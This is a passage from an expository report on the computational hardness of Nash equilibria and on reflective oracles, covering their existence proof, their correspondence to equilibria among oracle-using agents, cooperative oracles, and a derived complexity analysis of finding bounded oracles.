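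If P and PPAD differ, Alice can always win on some game. She answers every question with an exponentially small step of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, which is closely related to Nash's map. Bob could have calculated that step himself, so he learns nothing from her, and there must be games where he fails. Alice then surrounds each point he asked about with a tiny ball. Her rule moves straight toward an equilibrium outside the balls and blends that movement with the answer she gave inside them. Biggar and colleagues prove that the combined rule still converges.

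Alice's strategy defeats any proof of the conjecture that uses only the rule's answers at chosen points. The arguments against the first two families are of this kind. A proof that examines the program computing the rule could still succeed, but nobody has found one. Alice's strategy is no reason to doubt the conjecture itself.

The straight-line rule provably exists, but nobody can use it in general. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium to move toward, and the hardness results imply that players usually cannot work out the direction. Biggar and colleagues therefore reject the rule as a model of behavior. It was still useful in their theoretical work, because its existence showed that topology does not prevent convergence in nondegenerate games, which led them to look for the obstacle in complexity. They conclude that Nash equilibrium has become less attractive, and suggest describing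 a game instead by where the replicator dynamic leads. Under this learning rule, actions that do better than a player's average become more probable. Whether anyone can compute these destinations efficiently for every game is also an open question.

### Prediction, advice and consistency

How much this matters depends on what game theorists use equilibrium for. Robert Aumann argued in 1985 that they should judge a solution concept more by the relationships and insights it yields than by how plausible its definition sounds. By that standard, a hardness result counts against equilibrium only in the applications it undermines. Game theorists apply equilibrium in at least three ways.

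Economists who use equilibrium to predict behavior need players to reach one, so hardness and the communication bounds weaken this use the most. They undermine the assumption that players will reach an equilibrium in every game. Roughgarden adds that hardness rules out many structural results, such as convexity and duality, that economists often use to understand and justify their models. Prediction remains reasonable in games that are small, zero-sum or otherwise easy, if the players also have a plausible way to find the equilibrium.

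A more cautious prediction needs no computation. If players have settled into fixed, independent strategies and would notice any worthwhile chance to do better, those strategies must be close to an equilibrium. An economist can apply this to a market that has been stable for years without knowing how it became stable. But the difficulty of computing an equilibrium gives no reason to expect play to settle, and play may settle into a coordinated pattern rather than independent strategies, as when two drivers take turns at a crossing.

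Advice to a player is more useful in two-player zero-sum games, because an adviser can compute an equilibrium strategy that guarantees a minimum expected payoff whatever the opponent does. In general games the adviser may be unable to find an equilibrium, and following one does not protect the player if the others do something else. The economist Ariel Rubinstein, who is not the Rubinstein of the communication bounds, has long doubted that game theory gives players useful advice even without these difficulties. An adviser who has found an equilibrium can do more by announcing it to everyone, since each player can then quickly check that they would gain nothing by departing from it if the others comply. People who design auctions or matching systems can also choose rules under which good play is easy to work out, as Roughgarden recommends.

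Equilibrium can also serve as a condition on what rational players can believe about each other. Rubinstein argued in a 1991 essay that a game should represent how the players perceive their situation, and he found it hard to believe that people deliberately choose their actions by lottery. If a mixed strategy instead describes other players' uncertainty about what a player will do, that player doesn't have to randomize. In Matching Pennies, the matcher's 50/50 strategy is then the mismatcher's belief about what the matcher will do.

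Aumann and Adam Brandenburger proved a theorem about such beliefs in 1995. Suppose two players are rational, and each knows the other's payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the other believes they will do. Then the two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. The first player knows the second player's belief and knows that the second player will respond to it rationally, so the first player can give positive probability only to actions that are best responses to that belief. The same is true of the second player's belief, and together these meet Nash's condition for an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, the beliefs meet this condition only if both are 50/50. With three or more players, the theorem needs stronger assumptions about what the players know and where their beliefs come from.

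This theorem describes beliefs that players already have. It does not claim that they calculate an equilibrium, or that they reach one at all, so no hardness result weakens it. Hardness does make its assumptions less realistic for people, who would somehow have to come to know each other's beliefs. The condition would be of little use if some games had no beliefs that satisfied it, but Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has some.

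## How reflective oracles correspond to Nash equilibria

### Programs that predict each other

Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem applies to players who know each other's beliefs, but it does not cover how they learn them. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains why players that are computer programs cannot do so by reading and running each other's code, even with unlimited computing power.

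Suppose two programs play Matching Pennies and each has the other's source code. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that such a pair can be written. If each program runs the other to see which side it will choose, the simulations nest forever and neither program ever chooses. A better method of prediction would not help. Deterministic programs make definite choices, and in every outcome of Matching Pennies the loser would have won by choosing the other side, so the two programs cannot both predict correctly and respond well.

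A halting oracle, a black box that reveals whether any ordinary program eventually stops, does not solve the problem either. A program could use it to predict any ordinary program, but the oracle does not cover opponents that consult it too. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who observed in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly if it knows their design, but not while also playing the game.

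Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomize, but it also gives players a special status. The description of a game lists every player, and everything else is part of the rules. In the real world, a player is a physical object, no more fundamental than a rock or a cloud. The purpose of reflective oracles is to let a program reason perfectly about a world that contains other programs like itself, without a list of which parts are players.

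### The definition of a reflective oracle

A probabilistic oracle machine is a program that can flip a coin with any rational probability of heads and query an oracle, a black box that answers 0 or 1, possibly at random. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a probabilistic oracle machine and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The question is, roughly, whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. For now, M must halt with probability 1 and return 0 or 1.

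An oracle O is reflective on a set of queries if it meets two conditions for each query (M, p) in the set:

- if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O answers 1 with certainty;
- if M returns 1 with probability less than p, then O answers 0 with certainty.

An oracle is reflective, without qualification, if it meets both conditions for all queries. The conditions concern what M does when it runs with O itself, so O's answers must be correct about programs whose behavior depends on those answers. If M returns 1 with probability exactly p, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. Calls are independent even when they repeat a query, so the probabilities of answering 1 to each query describe an oracle completely.

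A program can use these yes-or-no answers to find a machine's probability to any precision by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten questions narrow the interval to a length of 1/1024. *Reflective oracles and superationality* points out that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

The definition stays consistent because the oracle can randomize its answer when a machine returns 1 with probability exactly p. Consider a machine L that asks about the query (L, 1/2) and returns the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that L returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, which would make 1 − x equal to 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty, which would make 1 − x equal to 1, also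 a contradiction. So x must be 1/2, which is allowed because L then returns 1 exactly half the time. The oracle must still answer correctly about L at every other threshold, such as 1 to (L, 0.49) and 0 to (L, 0.51). The brittle gate in the PPAD reduction avoids contradiction in the same way.

The definition of a reflective oracle does not always determine the oracle's answer. Let T be a machine that asks the oracle about (T, 1/2) and returns the answer unchanged. If the oracle always answers 1, T always returns 1 and the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is also correct, and so is answering 1 half the time. So there are many reflective oracles, just as some games have many equilibria.

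Fallenstein and colleagues also extend the definition to machines that may run forever. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.2, returns 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.2 and 0 for thresholds above 0.7, but their conditions don't constrain its answers in between. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, which requires the answers to switch from 1 to 0 at a single value between 0.2 and 0.7. A program that consults the oracle can then treat the machine as if it always halted and returned 1 with probability equal to that value.

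### Why a reflective oracle exists

The idea of reflective oracles came directly from game theory. Fallenstein (2014), in *Topological truth predicates*, described an earlier version that answered questions about sentences of set theory instead of programs. The post cites mixed strategies as an inspiration, and its existence proof uses the kind of fixed-point theorem that mathematicians usually apply to Nash equilibria. In a comment, Christiano suggested using oracle machines, an approach he had discussed with Scott Aaronson and worked out with Jessica Taylor in 2013. The 2015 paper adopts this approach.

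In the 2015 proof, a point consists of two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The first list gives, for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The second gives, for each machine, a number meant to be its probability of returning 1. At an arbitrary point, the two lists may be unrelated. The proof defines a correspondence that assigns each point a set of corrected points, and a point that belongs to its own set needs no correction.

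Two rules determine the corrected points. Under the first, the new answer to (M, p) is 1 if M's old number is above p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if it equals p. The second rule gives M a new number by looking one step ahead in its computation, counting a partly finished computation as a machine in its own right:

- if M has halted with output 0 or 1, its number is that output;
- if the next step is ordinary computation, M takes the old number of the machine it turns into;
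- if the next step is a coin flip or an oracle call, M takes the average of the old numbers of its two possible successors, weighted by their probabilities.

At a fixed point, each machine's number agrees with the numbers one step later, and therefore with the numbers any number of steps later. After T steps, M's number must be at least the probability that M has already returned 1, and at most the probability that it has not returned anything else. If M is certain to halt, both bounds converge to the true probability that it returns 1 as T grows. The first rule then makes the oracle's answers about M correct.

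Looking only one step ahead avoids a problem with machines that may never halt. Suppose a machine repeats the same query to the oracle until the answer is 1, then returns 1. If the oracle answers 1 with any positive probability x, the machine eventually returns 1 with probability 1. If x is 0, it runs forever. Its true probability of returning 1 therefore jumps from 1 to 0 when x reaches 0, which could prevent the correspondence from having a closed graph. At a fixed point, the one-step rule only requires the machine's number e to satisfy e = x + (1 − x)e. So e must be 1 when x is positive, but can be any value from 0 to 1 when x is 0. These values fill the gap, as the mixtures of heads and tails do in Matching Pennies when a player is indifferent.

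The rest of the proof follows the one that Nash published in 1950 almost line by line.

| Step | Nash's proof | The proof for reflective oracles |
|---|---|---|
| What a point is | A mixed strategy for every player | A number for every query and every machine |
| What the correspondence assigns to it | All lists of best replies to it | All corrected versions of it |
| When there is a choice of answers or replies | Two or more actions tie for best | A machine's number equals the threshold |
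| Why the assigned sets are convex | A mixture of best replies is a best reply | Each answer is either fixed or free to take any value from 0 to 1 |
| Why the graph is closed | Expected payoffs vary continuously | A number strictly above a threshold stays above it after a small enough change |
| What a fixed point is | A Nash equilibrium | A reflective oracle and the behavior of every machine that uses it |

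The main difference is the number of dimensions. A finite game needs only finitely many probabilities, but an oracle needs infinitely many because it answers questions about infinitely many programs. Kakutani's original theorem does not cover that case, so Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version, for which they cite a 1952 paper by Ky Fan. This version requires the space to be compact, which here means that every sequence of lists of probabilities has a subsequence in which each individual probability converges. Tychonoff's theorem guarantees this for infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1.

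The existence proof also shows that one can fix the answers to some queries in advance, arbitrarily and even incorrectly, and still find an oracle that is reflective on all the others. One can therefore construct an oracle for any chosen equilibrium of a game.

### Choosing an action with one question

Fallenstein and colleagues consider an agent, a program that uses a reflective oracle to make decisions. The agent follows causal decision theory, which ranks actions by the consequences they would cause. It has two actions, 0 and 1, and assigns every outcome a utility between 0 and 1. A second program, the world, takes the agent's action as input and returns an outcome. The world can be random, so it can represent the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in by choosing randomly among several candidates.

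The agent needs to know which action has the higher expected utility. The authors turn this into a question about a machine E, which runs the world once with action 1 and once with action 0. If the outcomes have utilities u₁ and u₀, E then flips a coin and returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2.

Averaged over everything random in the world, this probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent therefore asks the oracle about (E, 1/2) and takes the answer as its action. By Theorem 3.1, the oracle is reflective on this query if and only if the agent chooses an action with the highest expected utility. When the two actions are equally good, E returns 1 exactly half the time and the agent may randomize.

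In one of the paper's examples, action 0 earns the agent $20 and action 1 earns it $15. If utility is dollars divided by 20, then u₀ is 1 and u₁ is 0.75, so E returns 1 with probability 0.375. This is below 1/2, so a reflective oracle must answer 0, and the agent gets $20. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the better of them with the third, and so on.

In a world this simple, the agent could run the world program itself instead of calling the oracle. That method fails when the world contains another agent that does the same, because each simulation starts another. An agent that uses the oracle makes a single call and stops, so a world that contains such agents can run them without looping forever.

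### The agents play a Nash equilibrium

Now suppose the world contains several of these agents and its outcome depends on all their actions. The first agent's machine E₁ replaces only that agent's action, first with 1 and then with 0, and runs the other agents as usual. The other agents have corresponding machines E₂, E₃ and so on. Nothing else in the construction changes, because the other agents are part of the world.

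Fallenstein and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that the agents' probabilities of choosing action 1 form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries (E₁, 1/2), (E₂, 1/2) and so on. The proof applies the single-agent theorem to each agent in turn. The oracle is reflective on an agent's query exactly when that agent uses only actions that are best given what the others do. The agents are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when this is true of all of them.

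In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads. The matcher plays heads with probability p and the mismatcher plays heads with probability q. Since each player's action is the oracle's answer, p and q are also the probabilities that the oracle answers 1 to the two players' queries. The matcher wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails, so E₁ returns 1 with probability

(q − (1 − q) + 1) / 2 = q.

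The mismatcher wins with probability 1 − p by playing heads and with probability p by playing tails, so E₂ returns 1 with probability 1 − p. No oracle that gives definite answers to both queries can be right.

| Answer about E₁ | Answer about E₂ | What E₁ returns | What E₂ returns | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
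| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |

The correct answers in each row are the answers the oracle gives in the next row, and the correct answers in the last row are the ones it gives in the first. Two programs that tried to outguess each other would go through the same cycle.

The oracle breaks this cycle by answering randomly. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 about E₁, so p would be 1. E₂ would then never return 1, so the oracle would have to answer 0 about E₂, and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, the same steps would make p equal to 0 and q equal to 1. Both cases are contradictions, so q must be 1/2. If p were above 1/2, E₂ would return 1 less than half the time, and q would have to be 0. If p were below 1/2, q would have to be 1. Both contradict q being 1/2, so p is also 1/2, and the agents play the game's only equilibrium. All the randomness in their choices comes from the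 oracle's answers.

Every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs and two actions per player arises this way. Given an equilibrium, one can fix the oracle's answers to the players' queries at the equilibrium probabilities. By the stronger existence theorem, some oracle gives these answers and is reflective on all other queries. Theorem 4.1 implies that the fixed answers are also correct, so the oracle is fully reflective.

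Jessica Taylor (2015), in *Forum Digest*, calls this a one-to-one correspondence between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria. That is accurate for the answers to the players' own queries, but a complete oracle also answers infinitely many questions unrelated to the game. If a machine only flips a fair coin and returns the result, the oracle may answer 1 at the threshold 1/2 with any probability without affecting the players' behavior. Many complete oracles therefore lead to the same equilibrium, as Fallenstein noted in the comments on the 2014 post.

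### From oracle answers back to games

Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to turn a set of queries into a game whose equilibria provide correct answers to them (Theorem 5.1). The set must be finite, closed, and bounded. Closed means that the machines in it call the oracle only with queries in the set, whatever oracle they run with. Bounded means that no machine in the set makes more than some fixed number B of oracle calls. The query about L, the machine that contradicts the oracle, forms such a set on its own, since L makes only one call, which is about itself. The set cannot include a machine that keeps calling the oracle until it gets the answer 1, because no fixed number limits its calls.

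For n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players with two actions each, 0 and 1. Each query (M, p) has a main player, whose probability of playing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering 1. Playing 0 gives this player a payoff of p, and playing 1 gives an expected payoff equal to the probability that M returns 1. The two reflection conditions therefore hold in equilibrium, because the main player must play 1 if M returns 1 with probability greater than p and must play 0 if that probability is less than p.

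The payoff for action 1 is hard to define because it must match the probability that M returns 1, which depends on the answers M receives. M may ask the same question several times and get independent answers, but a main player acts only once and so cannot stand for more than one of them. If M asks about itself, evaluating action 1 also fixes the main player's action, while the oracle's answer is still random. The construction therefore gives each main player B copies, who play 1 with the same probability as the main player but choose independently. The payoff for action 1 depends on the copies' actions in the same way that M's output depends on the oracle's answers.

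Each copy has an auxiliary player whose role is to make the copy play each action with the same probability as the main player. The copy gets 1 for choosing the same action as the auxiliary player. The auxiliary player gets 1 for choosing the same action as the main player when the copy chooses the other action. Suppose the main player plays 1 with probability s and the copy plays 1 with probability c. The auxiliary player then expects c(1 − s) from action 0 and s(1 − c) from action 1, so action 0 is better by c − s. If c were greater than s, the auxiliary player would always play 0 and the copy would match it, but then c would be 0, which is not greater than s. If c were less than s, both would always play 1, and c would be 1, which is not less than s. So c must equal s in any equilibrium.

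For example, let D be a machine that asks about (D, 1/2) twice and returns 0 if both answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. With one query and at most two calls, the game has a main player, two copies and two auxiliary players. The main player gets 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, it gets 0 if both copies play 1, and 1 otherwise. If the main player and the copies each play 1 with probability x, action 1 has an expected payoff of 1 − x². If this were greater than 1/2, x would have to be 1, which would make the payoff 0. If it were less than 1/2, x would have to be 0, which would make the payoff 1. Both cases are contradictions, so 1 − x² must equal 1/2, and the oracle must answer 1 with probability 1/√2, about 0.707. A very short program can thus force a reflective oracle to use an irrational probability, just as simple payoffs can force players to use one in some games with three or more players.

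The paper calls this proof constructive because any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria will find the oracle's answers when applied to the game. It is constructive only to that extent, since it still relies on Nash's theorem to guarantee that an equilibrium exists. The set of all queries is infinite, so no single game of this kind gives a complete reflective oracle.

For finite sets of this kind, the problem of finding a reflective oracle can be translated into the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, and vice versa. This makes the comparison with Nash much stronger than a resemblance between two fixed-point proofs. But the construction of a finite game does not establish that a complete oracle exists.

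### What the correspondence adds

Nash's theorem starts with a list of players. In the oracle version, a world program can contain any number of agents, and an agent does not need to know which other parts of the program are agents. It asks the oracle the same question whether its outcome depends on an opponent, a coin flip or the weather. When each agent chooses its best action in a world that contains the others, their choices form an equilibrium, which is why Fallenstein and colleagues present their result as a foundation for classical game theory.

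They also compare reflection to self-ratification, an idea from causal decision theory that they take from James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. An action ratifies itself if it still looks best once the agent takes into account that it is choosing it. If two players of Matching Pennies can predict each other, a player who chooses heads has reason to think that the opponent foresaw it, and may then prefer tails. A player who decides to toss a coin gives the opponent nothing to exploit, so has no reason to reconsider. A reflective oracle imposes a similar requirement on all the agents at once.

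The result explains less about how players arrive at an equilibrium. These agents neither learn nor calculate one, and they agree because they all consult the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about each other. The shared oracle thus provides the knowledge that Aumann and Brandenburger assumed. An economist who doubted their assumption could reasonably ask why separate agents should share an oracle. The result does show that perfect prediction among equals is consistent, which the halting-oracle and simulation approaches could not.

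### Which equilibrium the oracle selects

When a game has several equilibria, which one the players reach depends on the oracle. In one of Nash's examples, two players gain by matching each other's choices. If we rescale the payoffs so that a match is worth 1 and a mismatch is worth 0, each player's machine returns 1 with the same probability that the other player chooses action 1. A reflective oracle can therefore lead both players to choose action 1, both to choose action 0, or each to choose action 1 with probability 1/2.

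With either of the first two kinds of oracle, the players are sure to match, because relying on the same oracle keeps them from aiming for different equilibria. With the third kind they match only half the time, because the oracle answers their two calls independently. All three kinds satisfy the definition, and the existence theorem gives no reason to expect a good one. Fallenstein described the choice of equilibrium as "outsourced to the oracle". Nash's theorem left open which equilibrium players will reach when a game has several, and here that depends on which oracle the agents share, which is also left open.

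Even a free choice of oracle would not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Suppose each player has a utility of 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's utility by 1/3. If action 1 is to cooperate, each player's machine returns 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2, or 1/3. Any reflective oracle must therefore answer 0 to both players, so both defect, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

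The players defect even if they run identical code, because causal decision theory considers changing one player's action while holding the other's fixed. Fallenstein confirmed this in the comments and added that it was not meant as a recommendation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which studies agents that use a reflective oracle to learn about an unknown environment, warns that even when the game is repeated, their convergence to equilibrium does not imply cooperation, because always defecting is also an equilibrium.

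One response is to change the agents. *Reflective oracles and superationality* describes an agent that uses the oracle to estimate how both players will act and checks whether a small joint change would benefit both. If so, it shifts slightly toward its part of that change. The shift would make the oracle's prediction wrong, so the prediction can hold only when almost no such improvement remains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result is close to Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would make one player better off without making the other worse off. But it is also Pareto-optimal for one player to always cooperate while the other always defects, so a persistent defector can exploit the simplest version of this agent. The agent can prevent this by defecting when its expected payoff falls below a minimum, but if two such agents set their minimums too high, they can end up defecting against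 each other.

Another response is to choose the oracle more selectively. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon proposed "cooperative oracles", reflective oracles chosen so that the outcome is Pareto-optimal among the consistent ones. *Cooperative Oracles: Introduction* gives the example of two players who each cooperate exactly as often as the other does. Any shared probability of cooperating is consistent, and a cooperative oracle would make both players always cooperate. Ordinary Pareto-optimality is useless here, because for every program with one goal there is another with the opposite goal, and any change makes one of them worse off. The proposal therefore counts only the players on whom a given player's behavior or utility depends, directly or through others. For finitely many players, *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima* proves that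 a suitable outcome exists by starting with a group that depends on nobody else, choosing a Pareto-optimal outcome for it, and repeating the process with the remaining players. With infinitely many players there may be no such outcome, so the post uses limits of optimal outcomes instead and proves that these exist with Kakutani's theorem and a compactness argument. The notion of dependence is also fragile. A commenter pointed out that if an outsider must give a tiny bonus to one of the two players, everyone depends on everyone, and the outsider's preference that the two defect counts again. The series had no solution to this. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for approximating such outcomes, but a reader showed that it could settle on utilities of 2, 2 and 3 for three players when 100, 100 and 3 were available.

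## How hard a reflective oracle is to compute

Theorem 4.1 of Fallenstein and colleagues turns any game with two actions per player into a set of queries, so an algorithm that finds reflective oracles would also find equilibria. Some of the hardness of Nash equilibrium should therefore carry over to oracles that answer only a finite set of queries. We can derive how much by combining that theorem with later results about games. The derivation below is this report's own and has not been peer reviewed. An oracle that answers every query is much harder to compute and needs a separate argument.

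### From a game to short programs

In a graphical game, a graph shows which players' actions affect which other players' payoffs. If each player has two actions, and their payoff depends on their own action and those of at most three others, each player's payoff table has at most 16 entries. The payoffs in a game with a thousand players then take at most 16,000 numbers to describe, whereas a full table would need about 10³⁰⁴.

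For each player i, let Eᵢ be a program that queries the oracle once about each of the other three players and treats the answers as their actions. It looks up the payoffs u₁ and u₀ that player i would get from actions 1 and 0, and returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. The programs can share one text that contains the whole game and differ only in the player's number, so they can refer to one another and still be short. Player i's action is the oracle's answer to (Eᵢ, 1/2). By Theorem 4.1, an oracle is reflective on these queries exactly when the players are in equilibrium.

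An equilibrium of such a game may require irrational probabilities, which no algorithm can print in full, so we must allow the oracle some error. An oracle is reflective within ε if it answers 1 with certainty whenever a machine returns 1 with probability greater than p + ε, and 0 with certainty whenever that probability is less than p − ε. Otherwise, it may answer in any way.

Let Δ be the expected payoff of action 1 minus that of action 0. Then Eᵢ returns 1 with probability (Δ + 1)/2, which is greater than 1/2 + ε exactly when Δ is greater than 2ε. The same holds with the actions reversed. A player therefore uses an action only if its expected payoff is within 2ε of the best action's, which is the definition of a 2ε-well-supported equilibrium. For example, if action 1 is better by 0.3, Eᵢ returns 1 with probability 0.65. An oracle with an allowed error of 0.1 must answer 1, while one with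 an allowed error of 0.2 may answer either way.

The translation is fast in both directions, so for these queries, finding an oracle that is reflective within ε is exactly as hard as finding a 2ε-well-supported equilibrium.

### How much error leaves the problem hard

*Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) shows that if each player depends on at most d others, where d is at least 2, finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1 − 2/(2ᵈ + 1). The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for ε equal to that threshold. Halving the threshold for each d gives the corresponding error for oracles.

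| Most others a player depends on | Hard for equilibrium errors below | Hard for oracle errors below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/5 | 3/10, or 0.300 |
| 3 | 7/9 | 7/18, or about 0.389 |
| 4 | 15/17 | 15/34, or about 0.441 |
| 5 | 31/33 | 31/66, or about 0.470 |

As d grows, the oracle threshold approaches 1/2. An error of 1/2 makes the problem trivial, because every probability is within 1/2 of these queries' threshold of 1/2. So if PPAD is hard, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed error below 1/2 for all such sets of queries.

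The proof starts from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about circuits with feedback, in which each node has the value 0, 1 or "undecided". The most important gate is PURIFY, which has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must copy it. If the input is undecided, at least one output must be 0 or 1. In the game, a player who always chooses the same action represents a 0 or a 1, and a player who randomizes represents an undecided value.

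For d = 3, three players copy the input, and two more, v and w, represent the outputs. Player v gets 1 for playing 0 if at least one copier plays 0, gets 7/9 for playing 1 if all three copiers play 1, and otherwise gets nothing. Player w gets 7/9 for playing 0 if all three copiers play 0, gets 1 for playing 1 if at least one copier plays 1, and otherwise gets nothing.

Suppose the input is undecided. The probability that all three copiers play 1 times the probability that all three play 0 is at most (1/4)³, or 1/64, so at least one of the two probabilities is at most 1/8. If all three play 1 with probability at most 1/8, v's expected payoff is at least 7/8 from playing 0 and at most 7/72 from playing 1. The difference is at least 7/9, so v must play 0 with certainty whenever the permitted error is smaller than 7/9. Otherwise, all three play 0 with probability below 1/8, and w must play 1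 with certainty by the same calculation. So an oracle that randomizes its answers about the copiers must still give a definite answer about v or w.

The algorithm that matches this bound first looks for a player with an action that is within 7/9 of the best whatever the others do. It fixes that action, simplifies the game and repeats. When no such player remains, everyone left tosses a fair coin to choose between actions 0 and 1. Each remaining player faces at most eight combinations of the others' actions, all equally likely. Each action must be better than the other by more than 7/9 in at least one combination. The average advantage of either action is therefore at most (7 − 7/9)/8 = 7/9.

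The problem can be hard even if each program makes only one oracle call. In a polymatrix game, a player's payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from playing each opponent. Deligkas and colleagues report their earlier proof that finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium of such a game with two actions per player is PPAD-complete for every ε below 1/3. Because the payoffs add up, a program can choose one opponent at random, with suitable probabilities, and query the oracle only about that opponent, without changing its overall probability of returning 1. Finding an oracle for these one-call programs is therefore PPAD-hard for errors below 1/6.

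A more lenient standard would allow the oracle to give a clearly wrong answer if it does so rarely. If it answers a query wrongly with probability w, and the machine's probability of returning 1 is a distance δ from the threshold, the player could gain 2wδ by always choosing the better action. Requiring wδ to be at most ε therefore gives an ordinary 2ε-equilibrium. Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding one is PPAD-hard for every constant 2ε below 1/2. Tossing fair coins gives a 1/2-equilibrium without any computation, so under this standard no fast algorithm can improve on coin tosses by a fixed amount unless PPAD is easy.

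For ordinary equilibria, however, their games have payoff tables too large to write down. To show that finding a 0.4-equilibrium is hard, their construction represents each node of the circuit by 8,619 players. Some players depend on 17,238 others, and each of their payoff tables would have more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. The theorem still holds because this number is constant. The oracle version avoids this problem because a short program can make the same query 8,619 times and take the majority answer.

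We could also allow an oracle to be completely wrong about a few queries. In the construction with three copiers, each gate needs at most five queries, so being wrong about a fraction δ/5 of the queries spoils at most a fraction δ of the gates. If the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true, finding such a mostly correct oracle is PPAD-hard for some small δ. But δ cannot be large, because *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for Pure-Circuit when more than 1/8 of the gates may fail and each node feeds exactly one gate. For generalized circuits, the corresponding fraction is 1/5.

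### Why bounded oracle problems need not belong to PPAD

These results show that finding a bounded oracle can be at least as hard as any problem in PPAD. They do not show that every problem of finding a bounded oracle belongs to PPAD. Theorem 5.1 does not prove this either, because it turns any finite, closed and bounded set of queries into a game whose full payoff table can be exponentially larger than the queries. Three queries with at most two calls each require 3 × (2 × 2 + 1) = 15 players. The table lists a payoff for each player under each of 2¹⁵ combinations of actions, for a total of 491,520 payoffs. Ten queries with at most five calls each require 110 players and a table with about 10³⁵ payoffs.

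Listing the game is often unnecessary. For three queries with two calls each, one can try oracle probabilities in steps of 0.01, which gives about a million combinations. Rounding an exact solution to this grid changes each answer's probability by at most 0.005, and therefore each program's probability of returning 1 by at most 0.01. So some combination on the grid is reflective within 0.01. The search time still grows exponentially with the number of queries.

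If every program makes at most a fixed number of coin tosses and oracle calls, each player in the game of Theorem 5.1 depends on only a fixed number of others, so small payoff tables are enough. A limit on oracle calls alone would not ensure this, because a program can toss coins to choose which of many queries to make. With both limits, finding an approximate oracle is in PPAD, provided the programs are also fast. The theorem does not require them to be fast, because "bounded" refers only to the number of oracle calls, and no computable function of a program's length limits how long it can run before halting.

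A short, fast program can still be hard to evaluate. If it makes 100 oracle calls, it can receive 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences of answers, and computing its exact probability of returning 1 could require adding up the contributions of all of them.

*The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* (Schoenebeck and Vadhan, 2009) studies how concise descriptions of games affect the difficulty of computational problems about them. One such problem is to tell whether proposed strategies form an equilibrium or fail to form even an ε-equilibrium. For graphical games listed by payoff tables, a polynomial-time algorithm can do this. In a circuit game, a short circuit computes the payoffs instead of a table listing them. For circuit games with two actions per player, the problem is as hard as counting the inputs that a circuit accepts if ε may be exponentially small. If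 ε is constant or shrinks only polynomially, random sampling solves the problem in polynomial time.

In their hardness proof, one player chooses between a payoff of 1/2 and the output of a circuit. The circuit's inputs are the actions of other players, who play Matching Pennies in pairs and so choose each action half the time. Choosing the circuit is a best response exactly when the circuit accepts at least half of its inputs. Answering a single oracle query can be just as hard, even if the program in the query never calls the oracle. Suppose the program tosses n coins and returns the circuit's output on the results. If the query's threshold is 1/2 − 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ and the permitted error is smaller than 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹, the oracle must answer 1 if the circuit accepts at least half of its inputs and 0 otherwise.

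When larger errors are allowed, a computer can check a proposed bounded oracle by running the programs and drawing the oracle's answers at random with the proposed probabilities. About 73,000 runs estimate a program's probability of returning 1 to within 0.01, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of a larger error. Sampling is impractical when the allowed errors are tiny. For a circuit with 30 input bits, accepting exactly half of the roughly one billion possible inputs and accepting one fewer differ in probability by less than one billionth. Distinguishing these cases by sampling would take on the order of 10¹⁸ runs, far more than trying every input.

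The permitted error therefore also affects whether the problem belongs to PPAD. If finding a bounded oracle with an exponentially small error were in PPAD, its solutions would provide short, easily checked proofs of whether a circuit accepts at least half of its inputs. Complexity theorists consider such proofs very unlikely to exist in general. If the error shrinks only polynomially, sampling can be used, but it gives slightly different results each time, and End-of-the-Line requires a fixed rule for the next node. Drawing one large random sample in advance and reusing it everywhere would remove this variation, which should place the problem in PPAD under a randomized reduction.

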